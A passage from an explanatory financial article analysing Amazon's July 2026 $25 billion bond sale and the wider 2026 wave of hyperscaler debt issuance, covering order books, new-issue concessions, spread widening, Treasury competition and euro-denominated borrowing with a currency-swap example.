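Alphabet's share price fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading when it published its September results, even though its cloud sales had doubled. Slower growth in search advertising and a loss on its investments contributed to the fall. The technology analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, blamed the fall on Alphabet using shareholders' money instead of its own cash for the buildout. Lango thought the demand for AI was real and the problem was how to pay for it.

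## Amazon's $25 billion bond sale of July 2026

Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds on 7 July 2026, though it had $104.7 billion of cash at the end of March and had already sold about $67 billion of bonds that year. Investors pushed back harder than they had in March, and the sale shows unusually clearly what it takes to get them to lend this much in one day.

### How the banks set the price

A company selling bonds doesn't know in advance what yield investors will accept. If it offers too little, it can't sell all the bonds, and if it offers too much, it pays the extra interest for decades. So it hires banks, called underwriters, to find the right yield by taking orders from investors. Amazon hired Barclays, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley.

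A well-known borrower usually completes a bond sale in a day. Investing.com's *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026) first appeared at 7:55 a.m. and included the final terms by 2:40 p.m.

In the morning, the banks announce which bonds are for sale and suggest a spread for each. These first spreads, called initial price talk, are deliberately generous. For Amazon's 40-year bond, the figure was about 145 basis points over Treasuries. Fund managers and insurers then send in orders, which the banks collect in an order book. An order can have a limit. For example, an insurer might ask for $100 million of the 40-year bond only if the spread is at least 135 basis points.

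If plenty of orders come in, the banks cut the spread and see which investors keep their orders. They cut the spread on Amazon's 40-year bond to 125 basis points, low enough that the imaginary insurer would have dropped out. The spreads on Amazon's other seven bonds also ended the day lower than the banks had first suggested.

The banks stop cutting the spread when they think another cut would drive away too many buyers. They add the final spread to the Treasury yield at that moment to set the new bond's yield, then decide how many bonds each investor gets. Investors can trade the bonds almost immediately and pay for them a few days later.

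Amazon sold these eight bonds:

| Maturity | Amount | Final spread (basis points) | Yearly cost of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, floating rate | $0.75 billion | 58 over SOFR | $4 million |
| 3 years | $3.5 billion | 40 | $14 million |
| 5 years | $4.25 billion | 55 | $23 million |
| 7 years | $3 billion | 70 | $21 million |
| 10 years | $4.5 billion | 80 | $36 million |
| 20 years | $2.75 billion | 100 | $28 million |
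| 30 years | $4 billion | 110 | $44 million |
| 40 years | $2.25 billion | 125 | $28 million |

The interest on the floating-rate bond moves with SOFR, a measure of the cost of borrowing overnight against Treasuries. The other seven bonds pay fixed interest, and on them Amazon pays about $194 million a year more than the US government would pay to borrow the same sums.

The fixed rates run from 4.60% to 6.25%, according to The DESK. The highest is almost certainly for the 40-year bond, so about 5 percentage points of it come from the Treasury yield and only 1.25 from the spread.

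### Orders of $62 billion and $41 billion

The usual measure of demand is the cover ratio:

cover ratio = orders ÷ bonds sold

News reports give two different cover ratios for this sale because some investors withdrew their orders after the banks cut the spreads. Orders peaked near $62 billion, or 2.5 times the amount on sale, at the wider opening spreads. About $41 billion, or 1.6 times, remained at the spreads Amazon actually paid, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026).

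Even the lower figure probably overstates how much investors wanted to buy. When investors think a bond will be popular, they often order more than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order. A fund that wants $40 million of bonds and expects to get 40% of its order will ask for $100 million. With $41 billion of orders for $25 billion of bonds, buyers got about 61% of their orders on average.

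Orders fell by about a third, from $62 billion to $41 billion, after a cut of about 20 basis points on the longest bond. If a second cut of the same size had driven away another $21 billion, Amazon would have had only $20 billion of orders for $25 billion of bonds. This calculation is crude, since orders don't fall in a straight line and the cut on the other bonds may have been different. Still, it suggests that the banks could not have cut much further without making the sale smaller.

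### The comparison with March

In March 2026, Amazon sold $37 billion of dollar bonds in 11 parts, with maturities from two to 50 years, and also sold euro bonds that week. The dollar sale was the fourth-largest corporate bond sale ever in the US and the largest not used to fund an acquisition, according to Treasury & Risk. Investors ordered about $126 billion, enough for Amazon to sell more than the $25 billion to $30 billion it had first planned. In July, Amazon aimed to raise at least $25 billion and raised $25 billion.

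Murugaboopathy compares a cover ratio of 3.4 in March with 1.6 in July, which makes demand look as if it more than halved. But the March ratio seems to use peak orders, while the July one uses the orders left at the end. Using the peak for both gives a smaller drop:

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar bonds sold | $37 billion | $25 billion |
| Peak orders | about $126 billion | about $62 billion |
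| Peak cover ratio | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Final orders | not certain | about $41 billion |
| Final cover ratio | not certain | 1.6 |

Demand weakened between the two sales. Orders in July peaked at $62 billion, but would have peaked at about $85 billion if investors had ordered as much relative to the amount on sale as they did in the earlier sale.

Bank of America gives a ratio of 3.2 for March, which would mean about $118 billion of orders. It may have counted the orders at a different moment. But if 3.2 is the final ratio for March, very few buyers left when the banks cut the spreads that day, and the final ratio halved by July. That would be more worrying, because it would mean buyers had become much more sensitive to price.

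Transport Topics points out that the July sale's cover ratio was below the 2026 average of about four for high-grade American bond sales. This is weaker evidence of poor demand than it seems, because Amazon's March sale was also below the average and nobody called it a disappointment. Very large sales are likely to have lower cover ratios because the amount investors have available for bonds on a given day doesn't grow when the borrower asks for more.

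The March sale also had lucky timing. The war with Iran had nearly halted bond sales at the start of the month, and Amazon sold just after President Trump hinted that the war would end soon. Investors who had found little to buy for a week probably had cash waiting. The July sale came after a busy June, in which the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX had each sold $25 billion of dollar bonds. SpaceX's bonds then fell so much that the drop stunned some traders.

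### What the extra yield cost Amazon

Investors can usually buy a company's old bonds instead of its new ones, so a borrower that wants to sell a lot in one day has to make the new ones a better deal. The extra yield it offers is the new-issue concession:

new-issue concession = yield on the new bond − yield on a comparable existing bond

The company often has no existing bond with exactly the same maturity, so analysts use its other bonds to estimate what one would yield. This makes a concession less exact than a spread, and two banks can calculate slightly different concessions for the same sale.

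Amazon paid a concession of 18 to 21 basis points on its longest bonds, according to the Bank of America note that Gerut quotes. The concession is the extra yield buyers received over similar existing bonds, and it is separate from the 20 basis points the banks cut during the day. If Bank of America measured the concession at the final price, a comparable existing bond had a spread of about 105 basis points, and the banks opened with a concession of about 40 basis points on the 40-year bond and then halved it.

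Suppose Amazon had paid a concession of 20 basis points on all eight bonds:

$25 billion × 0.20% = $50 million a year

Amazon's operating cash flow in the 12 months to June was $161.4 billion, or $50 million in less than three hours on average. Fifty million dollars is only about 3% to 4% of the yearly interest on the new bonds.

The concession on the shorter bonds was probably smaller, which would make the true cost lower. Murugaboopathy reports a median concession of 12 basis points for hyperscaler sales in 2026, and at that rate the concession would cost Amazon $30 million a year. On the 30-year and 40-year bonds alone, 20 basis points comes to $12.5 million a year.

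Amazon pays the concession every year until the bonds mature, even if investor demand for its debt rises next month. If the concession were 20 basis points on all eight bonds, it would cost Amazon about $730 million over their lives, before discounting. Amazon could easily afford that. The cost would matter more if Amazon had to offer a larger concession at each new bond sale, and its competitors might then have to pay more too.

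### What happened to other bonds

Spreads on other hyperscalers' bonds rose by 6 to 15 basis points on the day of the sale, according to Bank of America. Amazon's new bonds gave investors a reason to sell similar ones and suggested that the next hyperscaler to borrow would have to pay more.

Amazon's own bonds fell further. Sage Advisory estimated that the sale raised the spread on a 30-year bond from earlier in the year by about 20 basis points. That is close to the concession on the new long bonds, as would be expected. If a new 30-year bond yields 110 basis points over Treasuries, the price of a similar old one yielding 90 over has to fall to attract buyers.

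A 30-year bond with a yield of about 6% loses roughly $27 per $1,000 when its yield rises by 0.2 percentage points, which is more than five months' interest. Someone who bought the old bond in March and saw this loss in July has a good reason to ask for a higher yield next time.

Bank of America also thought the sale contributed to that day's eight-basis-point rise in the ten-year Treasury yield. Some effect is plausible because investors sell Treasuries to pay for new corporate bonds, and banks arranging a bond sale sell them to hedge against changes in interest rates. But the Treasury market is worth around $30 trillion, so one $25 billion sale probably caused only a small part of the rise.

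### How serious the pushback was

Bank of America wrote after the sale that "investors are pushing back". By its measure, this was the worst hyperscaler bond sale since Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025. But the bank thought the pushback was not very significant so far, because investors already expected heavy spending and demand for the bonds was still robust. SiliconANGLE wrote that demand "ran hot", based on the same $62 billion of orders.

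Bank of America's milder conclusion seems about right. Amazon cut the spreads and still sold every bond it offered. Its longest July bond had a spread of 125 basis points, compared with 130 for its longest March bond. The March bond runs ten years longer, so the two aren't quite comparable, but Amazon's long-term borrowing cost relative to the government's can't have changed very much.

The change looks larger over a full year. The DESK reports that the average spread on Amazon's bonds doubled, from 38.1 to 76.8 basis points. Some of that increase must come from Amazon selling many long bonds, which have wider spreads and so raise the average even if investors trust the company as much as before.

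The surprise may explain part of the weak demand. Large investors plan their purchases, and a fund that has already spent its cash has to sell something before it can buy. These investors had plenty of warning that the hyperscalers would keep borrowing. In March, Hans Mikkelsen, a credit strategist at TD Securities, predicted "more of the same". But investors apparently didn't expect Amazon to borrow another $25 billion that week.

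Amazon had also been borrowing often. After the March sales, it sold Swiss franc bonds in May and a record C$14 billion of bonds in Canada in June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt* that the company agreed to a $17.5 billion bank loan led by Citigroup days after the Canadian sale. The July sale came about a month later.

If Amazon is likely to sell more bonds in two months at a wider spread, investors have reason to wait for those bonds or demand the wider spread now. Bank of America said the sale should make investors even less certain about how much more AI debt was coming. Fear of more borrowing seems to explain the concession better than doubts about Amazon's ability to repay, since nothing in its results that week had changed.

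Amazon, or its banks, seem to have understood this. During the sale, word reached investors that Amazon had nearly finished borrowing for the year.

### What Amazon borrowed after July

Reports differ on whether Amazon planned to borrow again in 2026. SiliconANGLE wrote that Amazon had told the underwriters it did not. Transport Topics, which carried Bloomberg's own article, cited people familiar with the sale who said that it met Amazon's dollar funding needs for 2026 and that any further dollar debt sales would be "opportunistic". This narrower version is probably more accurate, since SiliconANGLE was summarizing Bloomberg.

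Amazon did not repeat even the narrower version when analysts asked about funding later in July. Its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said the company had "a lot of options available" and would keep looking at all of them.

On 9 September, nine weeks after the dollar sale, Amazon sold bonds in British pounds for the first time. It raised £4.25 billion (about $5.8 billion), more than it had first expected, according to KSL's *Amazon will raise $5.8 billion in first sterling bond sale*. The banks had planned to sell £1 billion at each of four maturities, from three to 19 years, and had more than £12 billion of orders before they set the final price, according to Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026).

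Orders then fell to £10.65 billion, according to Business Quarter's *Amazon raises £4.25bn in sterling bond debut* (2026). The final orders were 2.5 times the amount sold, compared with 1.6 times in July. Amazon was seeking much less money than in July, and investors had not been able to buy its bonds in pounds before. Spreads over British government bonds ranged from 53 basis points on the shortest-dated bonds to 93 on the longest, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊首次发行英镑债券，筹集42.5亿英镑*.

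At the end of October, Amazon disclosed that it can borrow up to $80 billion against the value of hardware it buys. It can draw the money from early 2027 until the third quarter of 2028, so the borrowing did not add to its debt in 2026. 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)继续为AI支出输血* (2026) reports that the lenders will have a claim on some of the hardware, though Amazon hasn't said which.

That claim matters to people who bought bonds in July because their bonds are unsecured, meaning no particular asset backs them. If Amazon went bankrupt, the hardware lenders could take the equipment pledged to them first, and the bondholders would share what was left with other creditors. Amazon is nowhere near bankruptcy, but $80 billion is more than three times the size of the July sale.

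Amazon returned to the dollar market on 1 December with $13 billion of convertible bonds, its first since the dot-com era, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure* (2026). Investors can swap convertible bonds for shares, so they accept a low interest rate. Amazon's bonds pay 0.75% a year until January 2030.

According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026), each $1,000 bond converts into 2.9306 shares. Converting pays off only if Amazon's share price rises above about $341, which is 30% higher than on the day of the sale. At $400 a share, one bond would convert into shares worth $1,172. If the price stays below $341, the owner can take back the $1,000 instead.

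The convertible is not much cheaper for Amazon than an ordinary bond once the cost of related contracts is included. Assuming Amazon could still have borrowed at July's rates, paying 0.75% on $13 billion instead of 4.60%, the lowest fixed rate in July, saves it about $500 million a year, or about $1.56 billion by the time the bonds mature. But Amazon is also spending $1.385 billion, almost nine-tenths of that saving, on capped calls, which are contracts that offset some of the cost to existing shareholders if the share price rises and investors convert.

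Amazon's convertible bond reached different lenders from its July bonds, which went to the usual buyers of high-grade debt. Many buyers of convertibles are hedge funds that want exposure to the share price. Zachary Griffiths of the research firm CreditSights had said in March that the hyperscalers needed to raise money from every group of investors they could. The convertible was the largest ever, excluding those that must turn into shares, according to 金融界's *AI投资热潮掀起史无前例融资潮！亚马逊(AMZN.US)130亿美元可转债发行创纪录 科技巨头加速筹集资金* (2026). Amazon still found buyers for it less than two weeks after Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in one of the share sales that borrowers had been hurrying to get ahead of.

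Amazon therefore broke the broad version of its July message in September. It is harder to judge whether it broke the narrower version. The convertible is dollar debt, but the promise is nearly impossible to break because almost any sale could count as "opportunistic". Investors who took it to mean no more ordinary dollar bonds from Amazon in 2026 seem to have been right up to early December.

Amazon also added $20 billion to its 2026 capital spending plan later in July, slightly more than the almost $19 billion it raised from the pound bonds and the convertible. The amounts may be similar by coincidence, but a company can honestly say it has finished borrowing for a $200 billion plan and then need more money when the plan grows.

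## How a large supply of bonds lowers their price

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold about $194 billion of bonds in all currencies in 2026 up to 7 July, including Amazon's July sale, according to Murugaboopathy, who used records from the data company LSEG. That is 79% more than the $108 billion they sold in all of 2025. Selling this many bonds can lower their price even if investors are no more worried about being repaid.

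### How the counts differ

Bank of America also counts $194 billion of bonds from the hyperscalers, out of $270 billion of AI-related bonds. But its 2025 figure is $136 billion, so the increase is 43% instead of 79%. The $27 billion financing of Meta's Louisiana data center probably explains nearly all of the difference between the two 2025 figures, as it did for the bank's narrower count.

TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026) counts $244 billion in bond sales by 9 July because it adds Nvidia and SpaceX, at $25 billion each. It compares this total with the same $108 billion for 2025. The comparison is fair for Nvidia, at least, because Nvidia had sold no bonds since 2021 and would have added nothing to the 2025 figure.

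Totals for dollar bonds alone are lower. *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) reports $93.3 billion in 2025 and $182 billion in 2026 up to 29 October. The 2026 figure is consistent with Vanguard's $132 billion to the end of July, because Alphabet and Microsoft each sold $25 billion after that. Meta's $15 billion sale in November raised the total to about $197 billion, more than twice the 2025 total. Amazon's December convertible would add another $13 billion.

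### Why lenders want more yield for a larger amount

Suppose investors are willing to hold $60 billion of a company's 30-year bonds at a spread of 90 basis points (the numbers here are invented). If the company wants to sell another $10 billion, it has to attract investors who thought 90 was too little, because those who accepted 90 already own as much as they want. The new investors will buy at 100. To sell $10 billion more after that, the company has to pay 110.

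The spread on the first $60 billion also rises to 110, even though the company is no more likely to default than at the start. Similarly, the spread on Amazon's older 30-year bond rose after Amazon's July bond sale.

Lenders stop at a certain amount partly because many cap how much they lend to one company. A fund with $10 billion to invest and a 2% cap can own $200 million of Amazon's debt. If it already has $190 million, it can buy only $10 million in the next sale, even if its manager wants more. It can make room for more by selling older Amazon bonds. TrendForce thinks many funds may have to do this, and those sales lower the price of the older bonds.

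Banks also cap their exposure to any single company. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) explains that they stay under these caps by buying credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company defaults. For most of the hyperscalers, the price of these contracts has risen even more than bond spreads. Part of the rise may come from banks that have too much business with the same few companies, although the price is often treated as a measure of how much investors fear a default.

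Index funds support the price of the new bonds at first by buying them. According to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026), the hyperscalers and SpaceX have grown from a very small part of a leading index of US corporate bonds to about 4.5% of it. But unless savers give an index fund new money, it has to sell a little of its other bonds to buy the new ones, so some of the price fall spreads to the bonds of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

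Eufinger and Sakasai (2026), in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*, estimate that AI-related debt of all kinds makes up about 15% of the US investment-grade market and roughly 30% of its net new supply (new bonds minus repayments). AI borrowers account for a larger share of net supply than of gross sales, probably because many other companies sell bonds mainly to replace old ones. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, some data center bonds are private placements that the main Bloomberg index leaves out. Index funds therefore don't have to buy them.

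The size of the whole market also matters. The five hyperscalers sold $47.9 billion of bonds in 2022 and almost twice as much in 2025, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Their share of US investment-grade supply was the same in both years because other companies also sold far more in 2025. The share did not rise well above that level until 2026.

The companies have also concentrated their borrowing in long-term bonds, which have the fewest buyers. TwentyFour Asset Management calculates that 41% of the bonds hyperscalers sold in 2025 and 2026 mature in more than 15 years, compared with 16% for the index. Life insurers and pension funds want bonds that long, but many other investors don't. By May, the extra spread on hyperscalers' 30-year bonds over their ten-year bonds had diverged from that of other non-financial companies, according to PIMCO (2026).

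### Bonds that don't exist yet

Bond prices can fall before a company sells new bonds. If an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that Alphabet will borrow again within a few months and widen the spread on its bonds by 20 basis points, the expected widening is 10 basis points, and the investor will ask for roughly that much extra yield today. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026) attributes part of the rise in spreads to this kind of caution.

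JPMorgan's strategists similarly described investors in July as "trying to rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance", in a note quoted in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026).

In most markets, lower prices eventually make sellers hold back, but TwentyFour Asset Management doubts that lower bond prices will make the hyperscalers borrow less. They have earned an average return of 17.75% on their invested capital over 20 years, so borrowing at 5.5% to 7% still looks cheap to them. MSCI, however, expects wider spreads to discourage some borrowing.

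TwentyFour's argument is the stronger one so far, since the companies kept selling bonds as their costs rose. But the 17.75% is a weak guide to what a new data center will earn, because most of it comes from businesses that needed much less capital, such as search advertising and Windows.

### What 20 basis points costs a bondholder

A 30-year bond with a 5% coupon pays $25 every six months and $1,000 at the end. At a yield of 5%, it is worth exactly $1,000. If the yield rises by 20 basis points to 5.2%, each payment is discounted at 2.6% per half-year:

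price = 25/1.026 + 25/1.026² + … + 25/1.026⁶⁰ + 1,000/1.026⁶⁰ ≈ $970

The owner has lost about $30, or 3%. The same rise in yield does much less damage to a shorter bond:

| Time to maturity | Price at 5% | Price at 5.2% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1,000 | $994.50 | 0.5% |
| 10 years | $1,000 | $984.60 | 1.5% |
| 30 years | $1,000 | $969.80 | 3.0% |

A 3% loss is large compared with the extra yield an investor earns by holding a company's bond instead of a Treasury. Amazon's 30-year bond had a spread of 110 basis points in July, which is $11 a year on $1,000. A $30 loss equals nearly three years of that extra income.

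An owner who holds the bond for 30 years still gets every payment. Most bond funds can't ignore the loss in the meantime, because they report the daily market value of their holdings and savers can withdraw their money.

### How much yields rose in 2026, and why

Murugaboopathy compared the yields at which 91 hyperscaler bonds were issued in 2026 with their yields on 28 July. Yields had risen on 78 of the bonds, and the median increase was about 22 basis points. Most buyers had therefore lost money on paper, but Treasury yields had also risen, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the loss came from the supply of hyperscaler bonds.

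TwentyFour Asset Management reported that the 30-year Treasury yield was 5.25%, about 40 basis points higher than at the start of the year, and that spreads on 30-year hyperscaler bonds had widened by around 30 basis points. Together, these changes raised the yield on those hyperscaler bonds by about 70 basis points. An increase of that size lowers the price of the $1,000 bond above by about $100, of which roughly $57 comes from Treasury yields and $43 from the spread.

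The spreads on newly sold bonds leave out the Treasury part altogether. These are the medians for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, in basis points, from Murugaboopathy:

| Maturity | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 to 7 years | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| More than 20 years | 108.5 | 118 | 9.5 |

An increase of about 10 basis points is small for a year in which borrowing grew so fast. It costs a company $1 million a year for each $1 billion it borrows. But the medians are a rough measure because the mix of borrowers changes. Oracle pays a much higher spread than Alphabet, so a year with more Oracle bonds would have a higher median even if neither company's spread had changed.

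Evidence from July suggests that something was pushing down the price of technology bonds in particular. In one week early in the month, the spread on Alphabet's ten-year bonds widened by 12 basis points and Meta's by 16, while the average for investment-grade companies widened by two, according to TrendForce. If spreads had risen by similar amounts on all corporate bonds, AI would have had little to do with the rise.

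The market-wide average can hide this sort of movement. In August, spreads on the dollar investment-grade index were still near their recent lows. But the share of bonds whose spreads had widened by at least 30 basis points more than the index over two months was the highest since the tariff shock of April 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

The effect of supply is harder to separate from the effect of doubts about the companies. Technology bonds used to have narrower spreads than the index, but by August they had wider ones. J.P. Morgan Asset Management blames the heavy borrowing, but also notes that spreads have closely followed the companies' free cash flow. When free cash flow falls, a company becomes a slightly riskier borrower and also has to borrow more. Both effects widen the spread, so a simple chart doesn't show how much each contributes.

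Microsoft's old bonds come closest to a clean test of how supply affects price. The company has a AAA rating with a stable outlook, its free cash flow was positive, and by October it had not sold a US investment-grade bond for more than nine years. Even so, the spread on its bond due in 2057 widened by about 15 basis points during October, to 74 basis points, according to Atkins. Microsoft sold $25 billion of new bonds at the end of that month.

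Its chance of default can hardly have changed much in four weeks, so actual and expected borrowing is the more likely cause. The test isn't perfect, because disappointing results from Amazon and Intel had unsettled investors in the same week.

### Competition with the US government

Government borrowing is the largest source of new dollar bonds. Axios' *America's capital crunch* (2026) reports that the Treasury must refinance $9.7 trillion of debt in the current financial year and cover a deficit of about $2.1 trillion. The deficit alone is more than 11 times the $182 billion of dollar bonds that the five hyperscalers had sold by the end of October.

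An insurer that needs to make payments in 2056 can buy a 30-year Treasury bond or a 30-year Amazon bond. If it buys Amazon's, someone else has to buy the Treasury bond. Banks also sell Treasuries to hedge the corporate bonds they buy. BNY found that banks had cut their holdings of long-term Treasuries by 12% in 2026 and increased their holdings of investment-grade corporate bonds by 9%.

Hyperscalers' bonds leave investors with more interest-rate risk than the same bonds from some other companies. Banks often sell fixed-rate bonds and then use swaps to turn the payments into floating ones, which gives other investors an interest-rate exposure opposite to the bondholders'. AI companies generally keep the fixed rate, as MSCI notes, so investors as a whole bear the full interest-rate risk of a long bond.

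Analysts disagree about how much this has raised Treasury yields. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts partly blamed AI borrowing, along with inflation and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve, for a selloff in May that took the 30-year yield to its highest since 2007. TwentyFour Asset Management thinks the bigger causes are the deficit, stubborn inflation and Japanese investors, who can now earn decent yields at home.

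MSCI argues that hyperscaler bonds are competing less with Treasuries. When hyperscaler spreads were very narrow, investors could treat the bonds almost as Treasuries. As the spreads widen, the bonds look more like ordinary corporate debt, and fewer investors see them as a substitute for Treasuries. MSCI accepts that enough AI debt could still raise yields on everything.

Economists at AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, found that announcements of hyperscaler bond sales raised the ten-year Treasury yield by nearly 4 basis points, according to Newsroom America (2026). They attribute part of the rise to competition for buyers and part to the AI investment that the bonds pay for, presumably because a spending boom can raise interest rates by itself.

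The 30-year yield had risen 40 basis points since January, so four basis points is about a tenth of the increase. The comparison is loose because the maturities differ, but it supports the view that AI bonds have added to government borrowing costs without being the main cause.

Demand for Treasuries has weakened only slightly. Since April, 30-year auctions have ended with yields a little above traders' quotes just beforehand, a sign that the government had to offer more than expected. But orders at these auctions have stayed within their historical range, and investment managers increased their holdings of long Treasuries by more than 50%, according to BNY.

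### Was the market saturated?

Apollo, an investment firm, calculated that the cover ratio for hyperscaler bonds, which compares orders with the amount on sale, fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July. Over the same months, the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point, according to Ma. The median new-issue concession rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026. Colby Stilson of the fund manager Brown Advisory told Murugaboopathy that credit markets were already showing "fatigue".

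Apollo's July reading seems to be based on a single deal, Amazon's. J.P. Morgan Asset Management found that hyperscaler cover ratios averaged 3.5 to 4.5 in the first half of the year. BNY concluded that demand for long hyperscaler bonds had held up well apart from Amazon's sale. It also warned that each point on its chart is a different company, so the trend depends heavily on which one sold last.

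Later sales give a better idea of whether investors had had enough:

| Sale | Amount | Peak orders | Peak cover ratio | Long-bond spread (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | $30 billion | $125 billion | 4.2 | 98 (30-year) |
| Meta, April 2026 | $25 billion | $96 billion | 3.8 | about 130 |
| Amazon, July 2026 | $25 billion | $62 billion | 2.5 | 110 (30-year) |
| Alphabet, August 2026 | $25 billion | $115 billion | 4.6 | 130 (40-year) |
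| Microsoft, October 2026 | $25 billion | over $100 billion | over 4 | 95 (30-year) |
| Meta, November 2026 | $15 billion | $58 billion | 3.9 | 220 (30-year) |

Alphabet's bond sale on 6 August was the same size as Amazon's a month earlier but attracted almost twice as many orders. The banks were able to cut the spread on the longest bond from 155 basis points to 130 (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). The strong demand suggests that investors had not reached their limit for this kind of debt in July.

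Alphabet attracted so many orders partly because it offered investors a generous yield. The spread on its 40-year bond was 5 basis points wider than on Amazon's, and BNY puts the concessions on both companies' long bonds at more than 20 basis points. Nvidia's concession in mid-June was only 5 basis points.

Alphabet also told investors, through its banks, that it planned to sell bonds in the US twice a year. 第一财经's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026) interprets this as probably an attempt to calm worries about a flood of new technology debt. The plan matches Alphabet's dollar bond sales so far in 2026, which took place in February and August. An investor who believes the plan can buy in August without expecting another sale in September, but the plan doesn't limit the size of each sale.

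No other hyperscaler then sold ordinary investment-grade dollar bonds until Microsoft did on 29 October (张, 2026, *微软时隔逾九年重返美国高评级债市*). Investors ordered more than four times as many bonds as Microsoft was selling (Söderlund, 2026, *Storslam för Microsoft*). The new bonds slipped by 2 or 3 basis points in their first trades, a small move for a sale of that size on a bad day for technology shares.

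Microsoft's credit rating gave it little advantage at first. The banks initially suggested a spread of up to 135 basis points on its 40-year bond, about the same as for similar bonds from lower-rated Alphabet and Amazon, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). The final spread on its 30-year bond was 95 basis points. An older Microsoft bond that matures a year after the new one was trading at 74, so the new bond paid buyers about 21 basis points more. Some of that difference is a concession, and some may reflect the older bond's lower coupon.

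Even though ten of the 21 largest US corporate bond sales ever took place in 2026, Microsoft sold ten-year bonds at a narrower spread that October than in January 2017, when it was paying for LinkedIn. The spread was 65 basis points in October 2026. In January 2017, Atkins reports, it was 85 basis points on ten-year bonds and 140 on 40-year bonds.

The peak cover ratio for Meta's $15 billion sale on 3 November was almost the same as in April, but Meta filled its order book by offering a much higher yield. The spread on the longest bond was 220 basis points, even after the banks had cut it by 30 during the day. That was nearly 90 more than in April, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债* (2026). The cover ratios don't reflect this price change, which was the largest of the year among these sales.

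Most of the jump must come from Meta itself, because a general shortage of buyers should have affected Microsoft similarly five days earlier, and it didn't. Meta's free cash flow had just turned negative, and S&P had lowered the outlook on its AA- rating from stable to negative, according to *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* (정, 2026). Meta had also just expanded plans for a share sale that could raise $97.5 billion, which shows how much money it thinks it may need.

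A spread of 220 basis points is still very wide for such a highly rated company. Moody's rated the new bonds Aa3, equivalent to AA-, and expects Meta to keep more cash than debt, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). So part of the increase may come from fear of how many more bonds Meta will sell, a supply effect confined to one company.

But a lack of buyers for very long bonds can't be the whole explanation, because Meta also paid more on short ones. Its bond due in 2031 has a coupon of 5.85%, while Microsoft had just sold five-year bonds at 5.20%.

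## Borrowing in euros and other currencies

On 4 November 2026, the day after selling $15 billion of dollar bonds, Meta sold €9 billion of bonds, its first in euros. *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the euro bond due in 2031 pays 4.30% a year, while the dollar bond due the same year pays 5.85%. If Meta needs dollars, converting the debt removes most of this 1.55-percentage-point saving.

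### Why companies sell bonds abroad

Big Tech companies borrow in euros and other currencies mainly to reach new lenders that haven't hit their limits on lending to any one company. A German insurer that owes its customers euros, for example, probably owns few of Meta's dollar bonds.

John Servidea of JPMorgan, which arranged sales for Alphabet and Amazon, argued to Reuters in June that selling bonds abroad also lets companies wait longer between dollar sales. By then, foreign currencies' share of the hyperscalers' bond funding had doubled to 30%, according to Bank of America. Aviva's list implies the share was about 37% by late June, after a large Canadian sale by Amazon.

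Alphabet has borrowed more heavily in foreign currencies than most Big Tech companies. It issued $45 billion of dollar notes and $35.8 billion in foreign currencies, according to the quarterly filing cited in EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026), so 44% of the total was in foreign currencies.

These companies also earn a lot of money in Europe, which they can use to pay interest on their euro debt. If the euro falls, their European sales are worth fewer dollars, but they also need fewer dollars to repay that debt.

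The last reason is that interest rates are lower. Corporate rates in Europe are in some cases more than 1.5 percentage points below American ones, according to Winnie Cisar of CreditSights in Marketplace's *Why Alphabet and other big tech firms are raising money in euros* (2026).

### How a currency swap works

Suppose a company needs dollars for a data center in Texas but sells a five-year, €1 billion bond with a 4% coupon. A euro costs $1.12. The company signs a cross-currency swap with a bank, which works like this:

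1. At the start, the company gives the bank €1 billion and receives $1.12 billion.
2. Each year, the bank pays the company €40 million, which the company passes on to its bondholders. In return, the company pays the bank interest on $1.12 billion, in dollars.
3. After five years, the company returns the $1.12 billion and gets back the €1 billion it needs to repay the bondholders.

The two sides fix all of these payments in advance, so the company is protected if the euro rises. But the bank won't accept 4% interest on the dollars, because dollars earn more than euros. Suppose the standard five-year market rates, called swap rates, are 4.5% in dollars and 3% in euros. The company's 4% coupon is the euro rate plus a spread of one percentage point. After the swap, it pays roughly the dollar rate plus the same spread:

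dollar cost ≈ dollar swap rate + spread on the euro bond + hedging costs

Without hedging costs, that is 5.5%. If the company could have sold a dollar bond at 5.5%, it has saved nothing, even though its euro coupon is 1.5 points lower. It saves money only if euro investors accept a narrower spread than dollar investors do:

| | Same spread in euros | Narrower spread in euros | Wider spread in euros |
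|---|---|---|---|
| Spread on the euro bond | 1.0 points | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |
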